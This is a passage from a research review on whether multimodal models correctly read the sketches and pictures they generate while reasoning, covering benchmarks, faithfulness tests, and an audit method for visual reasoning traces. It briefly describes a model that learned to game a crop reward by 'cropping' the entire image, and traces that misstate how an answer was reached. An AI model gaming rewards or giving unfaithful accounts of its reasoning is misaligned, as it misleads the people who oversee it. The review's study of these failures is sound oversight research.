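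So the model generates a picture by one route and reads it back by another. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LatentUMM* that joint training gives both abilities a shared set of internal features but doesn't coordinate the two routes. A model could then generate a correct scene, encode it and arrive at a different meaning.

Their example is a glass with a silver spoon inside, a yellow napkin over the rim and a red die. They report that the base model drew the scene correctly but then misdescribed its own picture, saying the die went in before the napkin covered the rim. This is the right kind of test for a reading error, but it is a single case, and a finished picture may not show which object went in first. They also trained BAGEL to make the two routes agree. Its score on a consistency benchmark rose only from 0.835 to 0.840, so either the training fixed little of the mismatch or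 the benchmark barely measures it.

### Giving the same answer in words and in a picture

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced GapEval, a set of 646 questions that a model answers once in words and once by generating an image. For example, one question shows three ducks and two birds and asks the model to swap the numbers. The model should answer "two ducks and three birds" in words, then generate a picture of them. GPT-5-mini grades both answers against a reference.

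The paper counts nine unified models, although its results table has eleven. The published scores give the share of questions each model got right both ways, so simple subtraction gives the share it got right in only one. For BAGEL, in per cent:

| Type of question | Both ways | Only in words | Only as a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 52.2 | 35.9 | 6.3 |
| Numbers of objects | 2.4 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
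| Following editing instructions | 46.4 | 12.8 | 29.4 |
| Reasoning | 2.5 | 33.2 | 2.9 |

The right-hand column is the relevant one here. On editing instructions, BAGEL produced the correct picture for 29.4% of the questions but could not state the result correctly in words, so a model that can generate a scene evidently cannot always describe it. In the other three categories, though, BAGEL much more often got the words right and the picture wrong.

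Wang and colleagues also calculate a gap score from 0 to 100, using a statistical model that adjusts for task difficulty. GPT-Image-1 had the smallest gap, at 50.61, and OmniGen2 the largest, at 89.47. BAGEL scored 71.52.

These numbers don't measure how often a model misreads its own picture, because the model never receives that picture back. Its written answer is about the original image or question, and only the judge, GPT-5-mini, looks at the generated picture. GPT-5-mini agreed with people on 92% of 200 answers, but when it took the test itself, only 30.3% of its written answers to the questions about numbers were correct. Having the reference answer should help it grade, but its judgments of how many objects a picture contains still deserve some caution.

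Unison's internal-consistency test has the same limitation. A model answers questions about the objects, colours, textures, counts, short pieces of text and positions in a supplied image. It then generates a new image from a caption of the first. A judge model, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B fine-tuned on human labels, answers the same questions about the new image. The tested model scores a point only if both answers agree and are right, so it gets no point if it counts six people in an image of five and then generates six.

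The last column of this table, calculated from the published scores, shows the consistency score expected if a model's reading and drawing mistakes were independent.

| Model | Reading the supplied image (%) | Generating the image (%) | Consistent and right (%) | Expected if unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 96.0 | 82.5 | 80.3 | 79.2 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 95.7 | 71.7 | 69.8 | 68.6 |
| TokenFlow | 93.0 | 47.1 | 44.5 | 43.8 |
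| GPT-5.2 | 98.6 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 85.1 |

Liu and colleagues treat internal consistency as a foundation for the other abilities they test, but their consistency test mostly measures how well each model draws. The scores are close to what they would be if a model's mistakes in reading and generating were unrelated, and they could hardly have been different. BAGEL scored 96.0% for reading and 82.5% for generating, so its consistency score had to lie between 78.5% and 82.5%.

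On simple questions, then, these models read supplied images better than they generate new ones.

### Answering directly or drawing first

*UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes models read their own pictures, but only as a step towards answering another question. The benchmark has 3,000 questions in 30 groups, including geometry, physics, charts, puzzles and illusions. In one condition, the model answers directly. In the other, it first generates a picture that might help, then receives it along with the original image and answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first for direct answers and then for answers after drawing, for the seven unified models with results in both conditions.

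| Model | All questions | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 35.84 → 36.10 | 2.1 → 28.1 |
| OmniGen2 | 31.99 → 31.87 | 4.3 → 4.6 |
| MIO | 20.70 → 19.00 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| ILLUME+ | 29.54 → 27.13 | 6.9 → 12.9 |
| OneCAT-3B | 31.15 → 28.80 | 8.4 → 7.4 |
| Show-o2 | 31.59 → 26.59 | 14.2 → 17.8 |
| Ovis-U1 | 32.15 → 24.19 | 13.4 → 0.3 |

Six of the seven models did worse overall when they drew. Ovis-U1's accuracy on charts fell from 90% to 32%, although the original chart was still in its input. BAGEL improved a great deal on mazes, but the drawing condition for mazes and jigsaws also has the model alternate between pictures and decisions, one step at a time. Some of the improvement may come from working in steps.

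GPT-4o gave two scores from 1 to 5, one for how well each picture carried out the intended drawing and one for how well the answer fitted the picture and the question. Wen and colleagues conclude that in subjects such as geometry, errors in poor pictures carry over into the answer. This probably happens with many of the pictures, since BAGEL averaged only 2.86 for its drawings and most of the other models scored lower.

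The second grade, for fit, doesn't measure misreading alone, because it also covers things like whether the answer suits the question and whether the reasoning is coherent. On charts, ILLUME+ got 1.01 for its pictures, almost the lowest possible grade, but 4.41 for fit. Its answers can't have fitted such poor pictures in any useful sense, so they presumably fitted the questions.

Good grades for the drawings didn't guarantee better answers either. When GPT-4o worked with OpenAI's image generator, its geometry pictures scored 4.69, yet it answered 27.0% of the geometry questions correctly with or without them. It may have misread good diagrams, or the diagrams may have shown nothing it needed. The grades may also have been too generous, because GPT-4o was judging pictures it had requested. Singhi and colleagues had much better results with a separate generator. When they removed only the generator,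 performance dropped on all six of their tasks.

The Unison benchmark has a similar track, with four-option problems such as working out which face of a cube ends up on top when a flat net is folded. The published figures imply that drawing lowered BAGEL's accuracy from 28.2% to 22.4% and raised GPT-5.2's from 44.8% to 47.2%, assuming a model's drawing score is the same whether or not it goes on to answer. BAGEL's accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing in both cases, so its drop is weak evidence about how it read its pictures.

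### Changing only ThinkMorph's picture

A model's written reasoning differs between a run where it answers directly and one where it draws, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the picture. *Sketch, Don't Paint* avoids this problem by freezing the text ThinkMorph writes up to the point where it would draw. The model then continues from that text with its own picture, no picture, or a substitute. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from the change to the picture.

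They used six benchmarks. One is a set of 600 mazes, on grids of 3 by 3 to 8 by 8 cells, in which the model has to write the moves that reach a goal without stepping into a hole. VisPuzzle and BLINK-Jigsaw are jigsaw problems, and MMVP asks about visual details that models often get wrong. The other two are ChartQA and V*, which tests small details in large photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the four benchmarks that had the full set of substitutes.

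| What the model received | Mazes | VisPuzzle | BLINK-Jigsaw | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own picture | 72.2 | 71.8 | 63.3 | 81.3 |
| A second picture of its own, from new noise | 71.2 | 72.3 | 64.7 | 81.0 |
| No picture | 24.2 | 71.5 | 65.3 | 81.0 |
| A blank grey canvas | 23.5 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 79.3 |
| A copy of the original image | 27.3 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 82.3 |
| Raw noise | 20.3 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

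On the mazes, ThinkMorph needed the path it drew. Accuracy fell by 48 points when the picture was removed. It was just as low when a blank grey canvas replaced the picture, so the drop wasn't simply due to a model trained to expect a picture receiving none. With a copy of the original image, which is sharp, familiar and relevant and lacks only the drawn path, accuracy was still 27.3%.

This is strong evidence that ThinkMorph reads its maze drawings, and reads many of them correctly. A rough calculation shows how many. Let u be the share of mazes where the picture shows a correct path and the model reads it correctly, and let b be the accuracy on the rest. If every such reading leads to a correct answer,

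0.722 = u + (1 − u) × b

If a bad or misread picture always leads to a wrong answer, b is 0 and u is 72%. If the model does as well with such a picture as with none, b is 0.242 and u is 63%. By this estimate, ThinkMorph drew and read a correct path on roughly two thirds of the mazes.

The remaining third is harder to explain because the researchers took each path from ThinkMorph's written answer and did not separately extract the path in the picture. About half of the wrong paths step into a hole. The drawn path may also go through the hole, or it may go around it and the model may have copied it out wrongly. A person could tell which happened in seconds by comparing the drawing with the written moves.

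Another result suggests that misreading was not the main problem. The researchers gave ThinkMorph extra training on the text it writes after the picture, to help it read maze sketches better, but accuracy rose only from 80.3% to 81.5%. However, they measured this when the model was combining answers from several sketches, which may already have cancelled out many of the misreadings.

### Answers written before the drawing

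Leaving out the sketch made no significant difference on VisPuzzle, BLINK-Jigsaw, MMVP or ChartQA, so by this measure the model did not use its sketches. On ChartQA, accuracy was 75.7% with the sketch and 74.8% without it.

ThinkMorph sometimes wrote its answer before it drew anything, so the picture came too late to contribute to that answer. This happened on 41% of the BLINK-Jigsaw items and 28% of the MMVP items, and the model kept its answer 98% of the time.

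On the remaining items, which were the majority, ThinkMorph had not yet written down an answer, but the picture seems to have mattered little there too. On BLINK-Jigsaw, its answers with and without the picture agreed 95.3% of the time, while its answers from two different pictures it had drawn agreed 93.3% of the time. Removing the picture therefore changed no more answers than redrawing it did. The model had probably already chosen an answer from the original image without writing it down.

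The results on ChartQA are less clear. Answers with and without the picture agreed on 78.6% of the charts, compared with 86% for repeated text-only runs. The researchers attribute the low agreement to ordinary variation in the text, which explains only part of it. The pictures may have helped on some charts and hurt on about as many others.

A model may process a sketch even when the sketch doesn't improve its answers. On MMVP, removing ThinkMorph's sketches lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, but replacing them with noise lowered it by 8.3. ThinkMorph was evidently still processing whatever image it received, even though its own sketches added nothing to what it already had.

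None of this shows how well ThinkMorph can read the pictures it doesn't need. Drawing a jigsaw with the wrong piece, or misreading a correct drawing, doesn't affect its score if it then gives the answer it wrote earlier. Giving an answer it wrote earlier could also partly explain ThinkMorph's low annotation-text alignment in Collins and colleagues' tests, where its drawings often indicated a different answer from the one it gave.

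### When removing the picture raises accuracy

On V*, ThinkMorph answered 58.1% of the 191 questions correctly when it drew a picture and 64.9% when it didn't, a difference of 13 questions. In six further runs without pictures, the average gain was 5.5 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

The pictures were harmful on balance, but they could have done harm in at least two ways. Suppose the question is about the colour of a small flag in a large street scene, and ThinkMorph generates a version of the photograph with the flag marked. It makes a drawing error if it marks the wrong flag or changes the colour while redrawing the scene. It makes a reading error if it marks the right flag in the right colour but then reports the colour of the one beside it. Removing the picture corrects the answer in both cases, so removal alone can't show which error occurred. Corrupting the picture,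 as in See2Think, wouldn't show this either.

When the researchers had ThinkMorph make a rough picture, using the same starting noise but only eight denoising steps, its accuracy was 64.4%, almost as high as with no picture. The fully rendered picture did more harm. With the rough picture, ThinkMorph correctly answered 15 questions that it had missed with the fully rendered one, and missed only three that it had previously got right.

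One possible explanation is that the additional steps add convincing but false detail, which would be a drawing error. Another is that ThinkMorph relies less on a visibly crude picture and more on the photograph, in which case the error could be in either the drawing or the reading. Testing these explanations would require looking at the pictures behind those 15 questions, then showing each one to ThinkMorph on its own and asking what it contains.

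On V*, ThinkMorph scored 71.7% when it answered immediately, without reasoning in text or drawing. Reasoning in text alone lowered its accuracy by 6.8 points, and adding drawing lowered it by another 6.8.

Drawing does not hurt every model on V*. Bagel-Zebra-CoT, which has the same base model as ThinkMorph but was trained on different examples, scored 52.9% with its pictures and 40.3% without them. Across three such models, answering immediately worked best in nine of 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. The researchers therefore recommend trying all three methods on about ten questions with known answers before deciding whether a model should draw.

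### Several rough sketches and a vote

Where drawing does help, *Sketch, Don't Paint* proposes replacing one polished picture with several rough ones, a method called sketch-and-vote. ThinkMorph makes a sketch in eight steps, reads it and writes down a path. It repeats this from new noise until three sketches have produced the same path. If that hasn't happened after ten sketches, it uses the most common path. The table shows the results on the mazes. The score for a full picture is the average of two runs, so it is slightly below the 72.2% reported earlier.

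| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average denoising steps |
|---|---|---|
| One full picture | 71.7 | 49 |
| Two full pictures and a vote | 71.8 | 98 |
| One rough sketch | 68.4 | 8 |
| Rough sketches until two agree | 78.7 | 25.8 |
| Rough sketches until three agree | 80.3 | 39.1 |
| Ten rough sketches and a vote | 80.8 | 80 |

The method scored 8.6 points higher than generating a single full picture, and it used fewer denoising steps. Most of the gain came on the larger mazes. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 69.3% on the 8 by 8 grids but hardly changed on the 3 by 3 grids.

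Voting works here because the wrong answers are split among many paths. If each sketch of a maze has a 40% chance of leading to the correct path, and the other 60% is spread evenly over twelve wrong paths, each wrong path has a 5% chance. Ten sketches will produce the correct path about four times and most of the wrong ones once or not at all, so the correct path usually wins even though most of the sketches led to a wrong answer.

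If the whole 60% falls on a single wrong path, that path will usually win the vote, and more sketches make that more certain. The researchers found this with Wan-R1, a model that solves puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, when one video was wrong, another took the same wrong route 55% of the time, compared with 23% on mazes. On 14 of the 72 Sokoban levels, an illegal route got at least three of the ten votes. Sketch-and-vote scored 77.9% on Sokoban, while a single full video scored 79.2%.

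Wan-R1's repeated mistakes are all in the drawing, because the model never reads its video; a tracking program follows the box and works out the route. When the researchers added a program that discarded any route with an illegal push, accuracy rose to 84.7%. The check needs only the rules of the game, not the solution. A similar check on ThinkMorph's written paths could reject the half of its wrong answers that go through a hole.

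Voting would also fail to correct repeated reading errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro reported five circles for almost every picture with more than five, so ten fresh drawings of seven circles would probably have produced a large majority for five. Voting removes only errors that vary from one sketch to the next, whether they come from the drawing or the reading.

Singhi and colleagues also generate several candidates for each picture, but choose among them earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro picks the one that best matches the request, and only that picture goes into the reasoning. This can keep a bad drawing out of the reasoning, but it depends on Gemini reading all the candidates correctly. The chosen picture can still be misread afterwards.

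### Paths that go through walls

A person can recognise some drawing errors just by comparing the sketch with the original image. *Latent Sketchpad* (2025) adds a drawing component to ordinary VLMs, including Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, and trains them on mazes. Most of the sketches are good, but in some the path cuts through a wall, or stops and continues from a distant part of the maze. The individual moves can look sensible even when the path as a whole is impossible.

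Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL both drew the start, the goal and the walls in the right places in about 99% of their sketches. Gemma's sketches showed a valid path from start to goal on 75.6% of 500 mazes, and Qwen's on 66.6%. On larger mazes than the models had trained on, Gemma's sketches gradually deteriorated until it lost track of its position, and Qwen's often didn't preserve the layout.

In these models, the added component produces features piece by piece, like those the VLM's own image encoder would produce. The model continues directly from these features instead of denoising an image and encoding it again, which avoids the mismatch between two encoders. A separate decoder turns the features into pictures so that people can follow the reasoning. People therefore see only a decoded version of what the model uses, and the decoder can introduce its own errors.

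*Latent Sketchpad* also reports how often the written moves were right, whereas *Sketch, Don't Paint* could not compare the written moves with the drawn path. Gemma 3 wrote the right moves on 72.2% of the mazes, close to the 75.6% on which it drew a valid path. Qwen2.5-VL wrote the right moves on 53.0% and drew a valid path on 66.6%, so on at least 13.6% of the mazes it drew a valid path but wrote a wrong list of moves.

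This apparent misreading is doubtful because each sketch comes after the moves it illustrates. The model writes a few moves, draws the path so far, then writes the next few. If Qwen wrote "turn left" and then correctly drew a right turn, the mistake was in the writing, and the sketch came too late to correct it. Only a mistake in the moves written after a correct sketch could be a reading error, and the published scores don't separate these mistakes from earlier ones.

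GPT-4o was the only model in the study that received the decoded sketches as ordinary pictures. With them, its success rate rose from 8.6% to 12.4%, although another table in the paper lists its score without sketches as 4.6%. The software supplied a sketch only if all of GPT-4o's moves up to that point were correct, so receiving one was a sign that it had made no mistakes so far. GPT-4o could have benefited from that sign without reading the path in the sketch.

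## What a misread sketch means for trusting a visual reasoning trace

Someone looking through GPT-4o's successful maze runs would find correct sketches followed by correct moves, and would naturally conclude that the sketches led to the moves. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The sketch shows what the model considered.
2. The model's later steps depended on the sketch.
3. The model read in the sketch what a person reads in it.

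If all three are true, a person can work out from the sketch where the answer came from. Otherwise, they may come up with a plausible account of reasoning the model did not follow.

When a model misreads its sketch, a person reading the trace can't assume that they and the model got the same information from the picture. The model may have relied on the sketch completely, and the more it did, the more this difference matters. An unused sketch is a separate problem, because the later steps didn't depend on it. When ThinkMorph wrote its answer before drawing, the sketch didn't even show what the model had considered in reaching that answer.

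Drawing errors don't necessarily undermine the argument. If a model plots the wrong line, reads the plot correctly and answers from it, all three premises are still true. The answer is wrong, but a person can see why by looking at the plot.

A plot can be good evidence that the model considered two curves without being evidence that it considered where they cross. Plotting code specifies the curves but usually not their crossings, which appear only when a program renders the code. A person notices the crossings at once, but the model may never have worked them out.

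### An invented trace

Suppose the water in tank A is x² − 9x + 30 centimetres deep after x hours, and the water in tank B is x + 14 centimetres deep. The question is from which hour A stays deeper than B. The following trace is invented:

- Plan: plot both depths for hours 0 to 10 and look for crossings.
- Code: draws both curves correctly.
- Sketch: the curves cross at hour 2 and again at hour 8.
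- Text after the sketch: "From the plot, A stays above B from hour 8."
- Answer: 8.

Everything here is correct, and a reviewer would probably conclude that the model found both crossings and chose the later one. But a model that detected only the crossing at hour 8, and assumed B was deeper until then, could have produced the same trace. Asking how long B was deeper would reveal the difference, because this model would say eight hours instead of the correct six.

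Suppose the text after the sketch had been "The curves cross once, at hour 8." If that is what the model read and used, it has accurately reported a mistaken reading. A reviewer who compares the sentence with the plot will find the mistake, but one who looks only at the plot will still think the model found two crossings.

The model could also have ignored the plot and set the two depths equal, which gives x² − 10x + 16 = 0, with solutions 2 and 8. If it then wrote "From the plot", its answer about the tanks would be right, but its trace would be unfaithful because it misstated how the model got the answer. Misreading is a different error, a mistake about what the picture shows.

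Researchers use "faithful" in different senses. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) uses "visual faithfulness" for whether each reasoning step is grounded in the image, which makes the misreading "The curves cross once" unfaithful. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) contrasts explanations that only look plausible with ones that reflect how the model made its decision, so the same sentence can be faithful if the model based its answer on it. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, because a clearer plot may prevent a misreading but can't make a model use a plot it ignores.

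### What the study of cropped images adds

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately the stated reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning. They set two requirements for traces that mix text and pictures. Causal consistency means that both the text and the pictures affect the final answer. Information sufficiency means that the text and the pictures each contain enough on their own to derive the correct answer.

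Information sufficiency requires useful evidence as well as an honest account of how the model used it. A model that relies on a useless crop and says so still fails the requirement, because nobody could get the correct answer from that crop.

To test causal consistency, the researchers put in false crops or written mistakes and kept everything else fixed. GPT-4o wrote the mistakes, for example by changing a colour to a wrong one from the answer options wherever it came up. The researchers measured

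effect = accuracy after the change − accuracy before the change

On V*, wrong crops barely affected DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. The table gives the effects in percentage points on HR-Bench, which has very high-resolution images in 4K and 8K versions. The last row is for a model the researchers trained themselves.

| Model | Text mistake, 4K | Wrong crop, 4K | Text mistake, 8K | Wrong crop, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
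| DeepEyes | −13.25 | −0.75 | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −4.51 | −0.14 | −3.16 | −0.55 |
| Trained with the new reward | −17.80 | −0.63 | −16.88 | −1.66 |

All the text effects in the table are statistically significant, and none of the crop effects are.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because an inserted mistake favours a particular wrong option, while a wrong crop often favours none. The fixed text may also contain a sentence where the model reported what it read in the real crop. The model could then answer from that sentence, even if it needed the crop to write it. So a small effect from changing the crop is evidence that the final step didn't need the picture, but not that the model never read it.

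The researchers also had GPT-4o try to answer each question from the crops alone. On V*, Pixel-Reasoner answered 87.4% of the questions correctly, but its crops were sufficient for GPT-4o to answer only 41.0%. So for at least 46% of the questions, Pixel-Reasoner was right although GPT-4o could not get the answer from the crops. Pixel-Reasoner still had the original photograph, the obvious other source of information. A person who looked only at the crops would have had a poor idea of what supported those answers.

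Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewards correct answers and the use of crops but doesn't check what the crops contain. When they trained a model with a reward for using crops, the share of sufficient crops on V* was only 7.9%, compared with 28.8% when they rewarded just the answer and its format.

Their remedy adds a bonus for good crops:

bonus = 0.5 × (1 if the crops are sufficient, otherwise 0) × (average crop size / this attempt's crop size)

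A separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, judges whether the crops are sufficient by trying to answer the question from them alone. Size is the number of visual tokens, and the average is over several attempts at the same question. Without the size term, the model being trained learned the trivial solution of "cropping" the entire image, typically twice.

The remedy greatly improved the crops. On V*, they were sufficient to answer 75.9% of the questions, and the model's accuracy was 91.1%. But substituting wrong crops lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, or seven questions out of 191, while mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.8 points. This is expected because the bonus rewards crops that another model can use, whether or not the trained model uses them. The method makes traces easier for a person to follow, but the evidence that the model itself follows them is much weaker.

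Liu and colleagues studied crops, not sketches or generated images. A crop repeats part of a picture the model already has, so the model can often do without it. A sketch can add something new, such as a route through a maze, and ThinkMorph's maze accuracy collapsed without its drawings. The finding that the pictures hardly matter therefore doesn't apply to sketches. The methods are still useful, since a researcher can change a sketch and its accompanying text separately, or ask a second reader to answer from the sketch alone. The warning about training probably applies too, because rewarding a model just for drawing does little to train it to draw anything it needs.

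### Quick to check and easy to over-trust

A sketch can be much quicker to check than a paragraph. Collins and colleagues claim that their marked-up images let users verify a model's reasoning "at a glance", based on how clear the marks are and how well they match the written answers. A sketch also helps locate errors. A person checking a written count of eight sheep has to count them all again, but if the model numbers the sheep on the image, the person can point to a specific mistake, such as a 4 placed on the grass. GPT-5 numbered them this way and misplaced about half its markers.

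Research on other kinds of supporting material offers some evidence for this. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged whether AI-generated answers about documents were true. Seeing either relevant passages or an AI-written explanation made them more efficient without making them less accurate, but the explanation also made them rely on the AI more.

People's impressions of speed can be wrong. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants checked medical recordings with AI assistance. All of them said explanations helped them validate the results, but phases with explanations took about twice as long on average as those with unexplained assistance.

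It is not always obvious whether a mark is right. *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that draws boxes and arrows on screenshots as evidence for its answers. Two people labelled the answers and the evidence as correct or incorrect. Their agreement was 0.84 for tasks about finding information but only 0.65 for tasks about guiding a user through a page, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

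The greater danger is that people don't check at all. Collins and colleagues warn that users may over-trust incorrect sketches. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices made charts with ChatGPT. The charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws, but participants reported high trust and satisfaction, partly because the charts looked clear to them. Some said ChatGPT often gets things wrong, yet the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data.

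In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, but participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. People may therefore also rely less on a wrong answer when the model openly states a misreading that conflicts with its sketch, such as "The curves cross once" beside a plot with two crossings. If the model writes only "From the plot, A stays above B from hour 8", there is no conflict to notice.

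None of these experiments tested whether people notice when a model misreads its own sketch, and no published study seems to have done so. The natural check is to compare the sketch with the question, but this will not reveal a reading error if the sketch is correct.

Checking that a drawing is legible can reveal little about whether the answer is right. In the digit experiment of Menon and colleagues, GPT-4o was right on 66% of all questions and on about 72% of those where its drawing was legible, so a legible drawing should have raised a person's confidence in the answer by only about six percentage points. Comparing the drawing with the answer would have worked far better, because the answer was just the name of the digit. That comparison fails in the tank problem, because an answer of 8 fits the plot.

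The person lacks information about how well the model reads its sketches. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied the reverse situation, in which people see a model's explanation but not the image. One model turned the explanation into yes-or-no questions about visual details, and a second model answered them from the image. One score was the share of "yes" answers, and another measured how well the explanation ruled out the alternative answers.

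When participants saw the product of the two scores, their accuracy at judging the model's answers rose by 11.1 points on one dataset, and they believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often. The score for visual details had a much smaller effect on its own. A score for how accurately a model reads its sketch might help in a similar way. With a record of what was drawn, a program could check the details, rather than another fallible model.

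### A practical audit

An auditor can test a trace's premises in three stages. The tank problem is a convenient example because its plot has an exact drawing record.

The auditor first computes the sketch's true content from the record. For the tanks, solving the equation gives crossings at hours 2 and 8. The auditor also compares the record with the question and looks at the rendered plot to rule out a drawing error. If the sketch passes, the auditor knows what a competent reader should find in it but does not yet know what the model finds.

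Either a person has to describe the content of a generated picture, or a vision program has to extract it and may make mistakes of its own.

Next, the auditor opens a new conversation, gives the model only the plot, and asks how many times the curves cross and where. The auditor should also test similar plots with no crossing or one crossing, because otherwise a model that always answers "two" would get a perfect score.

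One correct reading is weak evidence. A model that misreads a quarter of such plots will still get ten in a row right about 6% of the time. Thirty correct readings in a row are better evidence, since a model that misreads one plot in ten would manage that only about 4% of the time. These figures assume the mistakes are independent. But models often make the same mistake when they reread the same picture, as Liu found with lattices, so the auditor should redraw the plot in different sizes and colours.

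A model can also read a plot correctly in a new conversation but misread it in the original one, for example because its plan had predicted a single crossing. Repeating some tests with the plan included, but without formulas or coordinates, would help detect this.

Finally, the auditor removes or alters the picture in the original context. The auditor keeps everything up to the sketch, including the code, and deletes everything after it so that the model can't copy its earlier description. Suppose the auditor replaces the plot with one in which tank B follows x + 9. The curves now cross at hours 3 and 7, so an answer of 7 matches the altered picture, while 8 matches the code and the question. The auditor should run the reading test on this plot too.

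Answers also vary between runs, so the auditor needs several reruns with the original plot for comparison. Pictures altered with an image editor need a further control, because the editing process can itself affect the model. *Counterfactual Tests* removed objects from photographs and also had the same editor process photographs with instructions to preserve their content. Removing an object shifted the models' answers more than this control did. To detect small shifts, the researchers used the probability of each answer option:

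shift = ½ × the sum of |probability before − probability after| over all options

If the probability of the answer 8 falls from 90% to 60% and that of 7 rises from 10% to 40%, the shift is 0.3, even though 8 is still the most likely answer. When a provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the auditor has to estimate them from repeated runs.

Asking the model whether it used the sketch would be much easier, but *Counterfactual Tests* gives reason to distrust the reply. In its tests of eight open VLMs, explanations sometimes left out an object whose removal had greatly changed the model's answer probabilities, and sometimes mentioned one whose removal had hardly changed them.

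The table gives the conclusions an auditor could draw if the sketch itself is correct and clear.

| Reading with the record hidden | Answer when the picture changes | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Changes to match the new picture | The model probably used the sketch much as a person would |
| Reliable | Stays the same | The model probably didn't need the sketch, which is then an illustration and not evidence |
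| Unreliable | Changes | The sketch affects the answer, but a person can't infer how by looking at it |
| Unreliable | Stays the same | The model ignores the sketch or can't detect the change |

(If the answer changes to something that matches neither picture, the sketch has influence, but the cause could be a misreading or simple disruption. As in See2Think, an answer can also depend on a picture that makes it worse.)

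Even the best audit result doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, because the model may read a good sketch correctly and then reason badly. The audit also can't show what happened in the original run. It measures how the model tends to behave with that context and that kind of picture, so it is stronger evidence about many similar traces than about a single one.

Once someone has written the program, computing the content of a code-drawn sketch takes almost no time, so it can be done for every trace. The other stages take longer because they require repeated calls to the model. Reading the original and altered plots ten times each, then running ten continuations each with the original plot, the altered plot and no plot, takes 50 calls for one sketch. Collins and colleagues measured an average of about 25 seconds per question for GPT-5 without drawing. At that speed, 50 calls would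 take around 20 minutes in sequence, though they can run in parallel. Thirty readings of each plot would bring the total to 90 calls, and a trace with several sketches could need a separate set for each.

Altering the picture may take the most human effort. The auditor can alter a plot by changing one number in the code, but clean changes to photographs are harder to make. The automatic filters in *Counterfactual Tests* accepted only 35.5% of 8,000 candidates from one dataset and 41.1% of 6,000 from another, and some of the accepted edits were still wrong. A full audit therefore makes most sense for a sample of traces, or for a single trace when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.
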